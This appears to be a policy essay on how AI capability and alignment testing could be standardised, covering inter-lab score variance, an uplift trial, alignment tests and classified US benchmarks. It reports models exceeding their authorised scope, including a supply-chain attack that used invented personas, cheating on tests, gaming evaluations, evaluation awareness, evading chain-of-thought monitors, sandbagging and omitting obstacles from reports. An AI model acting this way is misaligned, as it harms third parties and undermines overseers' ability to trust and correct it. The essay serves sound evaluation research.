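In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each ran the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, on a set of school-level arithmetic problems, the American institute measured an accuracy of 96.4%, the British institute 94.8% and the Singaporean institute 89.9%. The teams shared their code and found that they had read the model's answers differently and set different limits on their length. After the correction, Singapore's result was 96.2%. Under a rule with a 90% threshold, the model would have been above the threshold in two institutes' tests and below it in the third's because of a detail in the software that extracts the answers.

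The teams deliberately used different prompts on a reading-comprehension test. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt and got a score of 82.7, compared with 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The American and British teams each reported a margin of error of less than half a point, but those margins cover only random variation within one laboratory's setup. The difference between the two laboratories' scores was more than twenty times as large.

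*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the Network's second exercise, on safety rules in different languages. The Network then turned to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how testers from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time. On about half of the 79 tasks in one set, Intercode, the models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Additional attempts reduced the uncertainty up to about the fifth, but made little difference after that.

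Several of the changes had fairly small effects. Different prompts lowered the Intercode scores by up to about six points, and doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that this second result may not hold for more capable models, and the results of McFadyen and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a large effect on one of the models, whose average Intercode score fell by 39% as the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. Seah and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the model they label E, while AISI's summary of the same experiment attributes it to the other, model F, so one of the two accounts must be wrong.

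AISI recommends quickly trying different settings to find the best ones for each model before the full test. This is a sensible way to elicit capabilities, but it means that two competent laboratories can publish different scores because one searched harder for good settings. For a test of dangerous capabilities, a regulator would usually have to use the higher score, because the model can evidently do what it did in that run. The exception is when the lower score came from correcting an error.

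### Reading the steps as well as the result

Nobody could have told from the score alone why the hacking attempts failed. Between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed involved faults in the test environment, such as missing tools or files. An automated scan of the transcripts flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode tasks but very few of the easy ones. Some of the hard tasks may have been hard mainly because of the network settings, though an agent that is already failing may be more likely to try going online.

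The two models also failed in different ways. Model E's reasoning got stuck in 55% of its runs, restating nearly the same plan from one step to the next. Model F rarely did this but tended to give up. Both failures score zero, but a tester or an attacker might get Model F to keep going with a firmer instruction.

AISI concluded that assessing an agent's steps is as important as assessing the outcome. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the argument with Narayanan that safety is not a model property, likewise holds that evaluators must examine the steps as well as the final answer. Examining the steps made a large difference to METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, since a tester who checked only the final submissions would have reported a time horizon of more than 270 hours.

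Reading transcripts takes a lot of work, and AI models can't yet do all of it. In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases. The AI judges were usually more lenient, and they missed inconsistencies that people noticed. A threshold based on an AI judge's verdicts could therefore shift by many points if the tester switches judges.

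### From the model's ability to an attacker's

Even a valid score describes only what the model did for a professional tester. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people could use a model's knowledge to perform laboratory tasks. Frontier models had already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and many people inferred that the models could help a novice make a virus.

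The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI models before being assigned to a group. They then worked without instruction on five harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

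For the main result, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). That difference is well within chance. On the separate task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

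The transcripts suggest why the benchmark results didn't carry over. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice couldn't easily spot these errors. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to handle the equipment.

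The same capability score can understate the danger from one kind of attacker and overstate it from another. Evaluators mostly fear that they have drawn out too little of a model's ability, and they are right to fear this when the attacker is skilled and has time and good tools. But a novice may draw out far less than the evaluators did. A standard therefore has to specify whose use of the model it covers.

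The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the central tasks. So few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some of the remaining steps. The models tested are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. The trial gives good reason to doubt that a high benchmark score in mid-2025 meant a large advantage for novices, but it provides little evidence about experts or the models of late 2026.

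### From use to harm

Even a precise measure of uplift would not be a measure of harm. Roughly, the extra harm to expect from releasing a model is

*A* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D*

where *A* is the number of people who attempt an attack, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are their chances of success without and with the model, and *D* is the damage from one success. Capability tests and uplift trials bear only on the middle term. Estimates of how many people would try have to come from police and intelligence services, and estimates of the damage from epidemiologists or engineers.

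The middle term also depends on what attackers could already do. If a free model with similar abilities is available, *p*₀ is almost as high as *p*₁, and restricting the new model achieves little, however high its score. A threshold that was reasonable one year can therefore become pointless the next, even if the test is sound.

For a pandemic virus, *D* is so large that even a tiny change in the chance of success would matter. Suppose a model raised that chance from 1% to 1.4%, the same relative increase that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. If 200 people tried, the model would add about 0.8 successes on average, which no government would accept. A trial would need more than 11,000 people in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting that difference.

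## Whether alignment can be tested to a standard

Capability tests usually have an answer key. According to Help Net Security, a model had to recover one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) to solve AISI's Zero Energy range, and nobody could dispute whether it had. An alignment evaluation has no end state like that, so the tester has to decide whether the developer or the user would have objected to what the model did.

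In its comment to NIST, Apollo Research distinguished a system's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (how likely it is to do those things in different settings), and its alignment (how closely its propensities match human intentions). A tester who measures propensities therefore has to choose the settings, and one who measures alignment also has to decide whose intentions count and what those people meant. Researchers have not agreed on how to make either choice, which may be why the International Network's guide left out alignment evaluations.

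### What counts as a failure

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications. One reviewer might call that an attack on oversight and another a misunderstanding. Testers would have to decide which it was if the standard penalised bad intentions, but not if it penalised disabling alerts.

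AISI uses the second kind of rule for cheating. Its hacking tests require models to hack within a stated scope and set of rules, and it counts breaking those limits as cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI says the label doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. It found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large effect. That makes the rate reasonable to regulate, because the developer can influence it.

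Such a rule only works if someone has told the model what the limits are. In July 2026, AISI's own testing went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had given agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. Willison quotes the technical report's count of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target relies on. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of a real project. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

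OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken two unsanctioned actions, points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. AISI accepts that this may have contributed. Trying to trick a stranger into helping with an attack looks wrong under any instructions. But GPT-5.6 Sol also used a public tunnelling service, which makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Whether that was a breach depends much more on the tester's instructions.

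### Two tests that rank the models in opposite order

OpenAI and AISI have both tested how well GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether it does better than its predecessor.

OpenAI's test recreated the circumstances of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, Astra never exceeded its authority, even without its usual safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. But in AISI's test, where all the targets were simulated, Astra did worse than the older models. It carried a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in only 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI ran this test before Astra's public release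 and switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a supply chain attack by the model. AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. Astra then proposed attacking a target outside the evaluation, found a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. It invented people to submit the code, built up their reputations with harmless contributions, and had other invented people vouch for them until the reviewer approved the change.

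Several differences could explain the reversal. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on both the model's willingness to attack and its skill. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been just as willing to attack but less able to finish. OpenAI's test came from a known incident, the kind of failure a developer will have worked hardest to remove. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how the test related to the model's training and to the incident, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

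The two models also behaved differently before attacking. Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. Someone who values asking could rank Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra ranks far below it on completed attacks in the same transcripts.

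AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Those runs are stronger evidence of misalignment than the earlier 29.2%, because the new limits were harder to misread.

Critics noticed that OpenAI advertised the more flattering comparison. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, although the system card included some. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, says the gap between the two models was 55.4% to 0% in one honeypot (a staged temptation), but only two- or threefold in realistic work environments. The post infers that OpenAI had trained away particular failures without fixing the underlying problem, and says the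 pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

The pattern fits that explanation, but there is at least one other. Many failures in everyday work probably come from misreading an instruction, as with the agent that silenced the security alerts, and training a model not to attack things wouldn't prevent those. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues against drawing any general conclusion about alignment from everyday tasks like these. A regulator could avoid that dispute by reporting the number of flags without drawing a conclusion about alignment from it.

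### Small changes in the test

Details of the setup can change the result even when the scenario stays the same. Apollo Research found that prompt wording mattered enough that it recommended averaging over several versions with the same meaning. AISI reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how much it tells people what they want to hear.

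A test can also cause the behaviour it is meant to detect. In its early work on deception, Apollo gave a model a scratchpad to reason in, but worried that this might prompt the model to play a deceptive character, so it repeated the experiment without the scratchpad.

Anthropic published recommendations on 13 November 2026 that address this problem for safety tests in general. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company warned that scores can change when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are made open-ended. It mainly criticized tests that send a single prompt and check whether the model refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on such a test, even though it would not help the people who most needed a reply.

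Single-prompt tests also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives an example from Anthropic in which a user seeks help with a romance scam one step at a time, claiming to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

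Testing a model in conversation with a simulated user is more realistic, but it makes the length of the conversation part of the pass criterion. Suppose a model has an independent 2% chance of giving a bad answer at each turn. It would fail 2% of single-prompt tests, about 18% of ten-turn conversations and about 45% of thirty-turn ones. The simulated user also says different things each time, so a standard would need many conversations to get a repeatable figure. Anthropic's examples mostly concern what a model tells its users, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a single task.

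A high score on a well-defined measure may not carry over to another model. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which a weak AI model had to teach a stronger one to judge chat responses. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, though they also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. When Anthropic applied the best method to one of its production models, the improvement was not statistically significant. This alignment problem was also unusually easy to score, and Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems are far harder to define and measure.

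### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It affects capability tests, since a model could deliberately underperform, but it is a bigger problem for alignment evaluations, which are meant to show how the model behaves when it isn't being tested.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, identified many of its alignment tests as tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation" (quoted in Tangermann, *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*). The same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

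A rise of that size could make a model look safer without any change in how it behaves in real use. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. The tester would measure a failure rate of 9.8% if the model recognised 2% of the scenarios as tests, and 7.9% if it recognised 20.6%, an apparent improvement of about a fifth.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is in real use, the opposite of what Volkswagen's software did for its cars. OpenAI studied models that do a lot of "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how they will be graded or monitored. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test situations. OpenAI called this somewhat surprising and thinks a model's guess about what the test measures may explain part of it. A regulator therefore can't treat every score as a best case,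 and can't correct a score for evaluation awareness without knowing whether it raised or lowered that model's score on that test.

Models that did better in OpenAI's tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests kept some value for comparing models. But the comparison holds only within one kind of test, because the same two models ranked in opposite order on OpenAI's scope test and AISI's simulation.

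Researchers also cannot measure models' awareness of being tested very well. OpenAI's figures for metagaming count only what a model writes in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before answering. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result for GPT-6 Astra. The model may have attacked more freely because it had noticed signs that the environment was simulated.

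More realistic tests should help for a while, but OpenAI says that the next generation of models may easily detect that a test environment is artificial even when the current generation does not. A standard that kept the same scenarios for several years would therefore lose validity, even if developers never saw those scenarios.

### The release that OpenAI called off

In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico also attributes the decision to this kind of behaviour, but cites no source. An alignment criterion can evidently affect whether a company releases a model, though turning it into a public criterion would be harder.

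"Staying within authorised scope" describes what a test would measure, but a public criterion would also need to specify the scenarios, the wording of the authorisation, the number of runs and the failure rate above which a model counts as unreliable. OpenAI has presumably written some of this down, since it has required its most capable models to pass alignment evaluations before internal use since the summer, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card.

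Outsiders can't infer OpenAI's threshold for releasing a model from its decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though independent testers had found simulated supply-chain attacks. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month later and then released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, which reported that the model's results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations but that it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse than both of the others, or OpenAI may have applied a stricter rule that month; someone with the scores for all three models could tell which.

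Those decisions would be consistent with a rule that a new model must do no worse than the last one released. Such a rule would be easy to publish and would suit tests that are better at comparing models than at measuring absolute rates. But it would allow whatever failures the previous model had. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean the company is losing ground. The rule would also have to specify which tests count, since GPT-6 Astra would have passed on OpenAI's scope test and failed on AISI's.

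An absolute standard of reliability, like the statistical guarantee that Apollo expects of a mature field, would take a lot of testing. Even 54,000 runs without a breach, about as many as in OpenAI's coding simulation, would only rule out breach rates above roughly 1 in 18,000 tasks, with 95% confidence. The worst failures may also occur only under a combination of circumstances that nobody thought to test, which is part of why Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems.

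Outsiders could check the result if they had the model. OpenAI reported that in the summer of 2025 it and Anthropic each ran their own safety and misalignment tests on the other's models, so an organisation can apply its methods to models it didn't develop. Those models were already public, but outsiders normally never see a shelved model. AISI had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release, and a government that wanted to learn from cases like GPT-6.1 could ask for the same access to models that fail.

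### What a standard could require in the meantime

A government could leave the word "aligned" out of its standard and regulate named behaviours instead. Anthropic took a similar approach to wellbeing, a concept that is at least as contested. Its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail and to cite evidence for why it matters.

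Exceeding authorised scope is probably the best candidate, because a tester can often score it from a log of the agent's actions without deciding what the agent intended. AISI's experience suggests what the rule should contain:

- a list of the systems and accounts the agent may use, with everything else out of bounds
- a statement that silence or an automated reply doesn't count as permission
- separate counts of attempted and completed breaches, since counting only completions favours a clumsy model
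- a fixed number of runs, with and without the developer's safeguards

If a model had broken such a rule in a test, the regulator would have had a specific reason to demand stronger sandboxing or monitoring, but a pass would have shown only that the model can follow that rule in the scenarios tested.

The standard could also require developers to run certain scenarios. OpenAI's tests for the GPT-6.2 models already cover several failures that it could include, such as bypassing an explicit denial, hiding obstacles from the user, destroying or exposing data, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. AISI found information from past incidents valuable in designing its simulation. A regulator could turn each serious incident into a family of scenarios and vary the details between tests, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass one version. This would catch failures that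 recurred, but AISI calls the detection of failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

A duty to report failures needs the least theory. At present, the victim sometimes discloses the failure. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, and in September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI now publishes some cases voluntarily under its own reporting framework. However, a company with good monitoring will find more failures than one with poor monitoring, so a regulator that used the number of reports as a pass criterion would reward poor monitoring. OpenAI also notes that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that different workloads make models hard to compare.

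Finally, a standard could require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, as *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes. For alignment, the main assumption is that the model behaves in real use roughly as it did in the test. A developer might support this by comparing the model's behavior in tests and in real use, as OpenAI has done. Stating and defending assumptions overlaps with making a safety case, but a company could do it for a single test.

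### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. If they could identify the internal activity associated with deception, testers could look for it directly, and it would matter less if the model behaved better during tests than it otherwise would. Apollo Research made this argument to NIST in early 2024, saying that most evaluations looked only at a model's inputs and outputs, and that testers would need stronger methods, such as ones based on interpretability, to be more confident that a model lacked some property. But it recommended adding these methods "as they improve".

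The need has grown since then. Testers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, but the model produces that too and may learn to control it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected. The researchers had told it to evade monitoring in most of these tests, so the results show an ability more than a tendency. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

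So far, interpretability has not filled that gap at OpenAI. *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches the company invests in: fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. All three depend on what the model does or writes. OpenAI has a strong interest in having an internal measure and would probably feature one if it were ready to support release decisions, though the lack of one in the paper doesn't prove that internal measures don't work.

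Some of the disagreement about constructs would also carry over to internal measures. A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on examples of honest and deceptive answers. Somebody has to label the examples first, and people who disagree about which answers are deceptive would train different probes. The probe might also detect something that merely accompanies deception in the examples, such as role-play.

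Rare failures are a problem here too. Suppose that a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, only about 9% of the flagged answers will be deceptive. An investigator could still use the probe, since finding one real case is worth checking eleven or twelve transcripts, but a regulator could not refuse a release because of the flags alone. And if a law named a particular probe, developers would have a reason to train models not to trigger it, whether or not the models became more honest.

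Internal measures might be useful sooner for the narrower task of checking whether a model had recognised that it was being tested. A tester who found signs of recognition could discard the run or build a more realistic scenario. A false alarm would then waste some computing time rather than block a product launch.

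## Whether test content should be public or secret

The main argument for keeping tests secret is that a developer who has seen a test's content can train its model to pass. If a law names a particular probe, for example, the developer can train the model not to trigger it. Secrecy also matters for dangerous-capability tests because an attacker could learn something from a good question about making a toxin, or from a simulated network with a real unpatched flaw.

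Other scientists can't repeat a secret test, so its mistakes may last until the owner notices them. Companies can't prepare for it either, and one that gets a bad result will find it hard to show a court what was wrong with the test.

### How a published test wears out

Contamination happens when test material gets into a model's training data, which lets the model answer from memory. This can happen by accident, because developers train on text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the solutions. At least three frontier models were trained on some of SWE-bench Verified.

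Suppose that a chemistry test has 200 questions and that a model knows enough to answer half of them. If it remembers the answers to 80 questions from training, it gets those 80 right and half of the other 120, for a score of 70%. In general,

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

where *c* is the share of questions the model remembers and *p* is its success rate on questions it hasn't seen. A tester who knew *c* could work back to *p*, but usually nobody knows it, including the developer.

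In a dangerous-capability test, contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A rule with a 60% threshold would restrict it wrongly, which is unfair to the developer but doesn't put the public at risk. Deliberate training is more worrying, because the developer wants a low score and could train the model to refuse the published questions or get them wrong. If this worked on 160 of the 200 questions and the model still answered half of the other 40 correctly, it would score 10%. An attacker who asked different questions would still get a right answer half the time. An honest developer could produce a milder version of this result by using the published questions as examples of what to refuse.

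Overfitting means tuning a model to the peculiarities of one test, so that the score improves but the underlying property doesn't. It can happen even if the model never sees the test questions in training. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 50%, runs them all on a 100-question test where lower scores are safer, and releases the one with the lowest score. If the versions' errors are independent, that score will average about 41% by luck. On fresh questions, the released version would score about 50%.

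A tester can avoid both problems by running the final model on questions the developer has never had access to, although the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

But hidden questions are harder to correct. Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath private and had reported known errors in only 2% of the problems before its own review raised the figure to 42%. The owner of a secret test can fix errors only if it looks for them. If Singapore's institute had not shared code with its American and British partners, it might still be reporting a score for Llama 3.1 that was more than six points too low.

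### Executive Order 14409

The United States chose secrecy for its main test of frontier models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency). They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials. NIST, which has traditionally developed AI benchmarks and standards, has only a consultative role, as the National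 Law Review notes.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development will be covered. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. Under the text, the 30 days come before this early release, not before public release as some press accounts said. According to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, officials had previously considered a 90-day review.

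The order fixes or assigns all four parts of a testing standard, but outsiders can see rather little of them:

| Part | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Construct | The phrase "advanced cyber capabilities"; the order does not mention biology or alignment |
| Protocol | Nothing, because the benchmark is classified |
| Threshold | Nothing; the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
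| Consequence | The outline of government access and early release to partners, without the detailed terms |

Section 3 of the order cannot be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer that declines to participate does not breach the order. But this limit applies only to Section 3, and the government kept its other powers. The same month, it used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market. Mondaq expected participation to be close to mandatory in practice because companies that decline risk national-security scrutiny, and Anthropic's experience makes that easy to believe.

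### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete but would not disclose its contents. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read it. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the government would not "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August, a larger group including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft went to Washington to review the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

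Outsiders know about the framework's content mostly from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August, citing people briefed on White House meetings, that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. In September, a source in another Axios *Scoop* (2026) summed up the government's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework leaves out open models, which is odd for a scheme meant to anticipate cyberattacks, since anyone can download an open model and no government can recall it. AISI has found an open-weight model that performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks.

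Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It also asked about the participating companies and the scheme's legal authority. It sued four agencies on 1 September, arguing in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

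The first release came quickly. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described 132 pages that officials had redacted almost completely. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and on 30 October the government refused all of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of what it withheld:

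- a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government identified as the record on legal authority
- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared

Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The government does not appear to have released the framework since.

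The index lists messages about trusted partners starting on 25 June, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. It also shows that the government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies to classified information, although its official had spoken in August as if the framework were unclassified. The framework may repeat classified material such as the threshold, or officials may have classified the framework later.

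### The reasons for secrecy

The government has a good case for hiding the benchmark itself. Hickok, who opposes the order, gives the main reason in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026): a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. The NSA could also build tasks from unpatched flaws in real software, which would make the test more realistic than a public one and much more dangerous to leak. Classification also protects against contamination.

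Hiding the names of the trusted partners is also reasonable. The government told Protect Democracy that it derived the list from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. Thieves could also use a public list to learn which organisations have early access to the most capable models.

The reasons for secrecy apply less well to the threshold. A developer that wanted to stay just under a published limit couldn't accurately measure its own model against it without the hidden tasks. Export controls on encryption and chips have long used published thresholds, but they are an imperfect precedent for a limit on a hidden test, because a company can work out a key length for itself. AISI also describes its network ranges, publishes success rates and admits faults such as the misconfigured router, apparently without giving attackers much they could use.

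The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules of participation. A hacker would learn almost nothing from knowing how a developer applies, who sees its model and how long it waits for an answer. The government didn't claim a security reason for withholding the document on legal authority, and relied on an exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice.

### Objections to classified criteria

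Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objects mainly to the lack of accountability. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Smaller companies, researchers and journalists can't find out what the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. She contrasts this with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records lets outsiders check the decision. She also predicted in June that freedom-of-information requests would not get the benchmark or its results released, and the lawsuit has so far gone as she expected.

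Hickok's comparison is inexact, because a drug company can't sell a drug without approval, while the order gives no agency the power to stop a release. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further and claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. Nothing in the order's text supports this. But a company that remembers what happened to Anthropic may behave as though the claim were true, and it would have no way to show that the NSA had treated it worse than a rival. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court.

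Secrecy probably hurts small developers the most. The three largest laboratories read a draft of the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers worry about safety frameworks that entrench closed, "government-approved" models.

Errors in the test may also go unnoticed. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu observes that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they might not look for faulty tasks or a badly chosen computing budget. Audits have found serious faults in benchmarks that many more people had examined, so it would be surprising if a test built in 60 days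 had none.

Hickok also cites news that the administration asked CAISI, as it was then called, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the assessments stayed unpublished, outsiders could not compare them with the NSA's decisions.

### Public methods with unseen questions

A government can publish a test's method while keeping its data secret, as NIST does in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to the road map NIST (2026) published in July, outside experts supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them all on the same data and scores them the same way. It then publishes each model's name, task, score and margin of error.

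This design helps treat developers equally, because they all face the same questions and none can train on them. It also helps expose contamination in other tests. If the model in the chemistry example scored 70% on 200 public questions and 50% on 200 hidden ones of the same difficulty, the gap would be more than four times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance.

AITE is still far from a safety test. It started with three tasks, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos, and had results for only one model. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a result is not an endorsement. It plans to add many more tasks, perhaps hundreds. A more serious limit for a regulator is that NIST tests only the systems their owners submit, so a developer can keep a worrying model out.

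### Held-out expert questions

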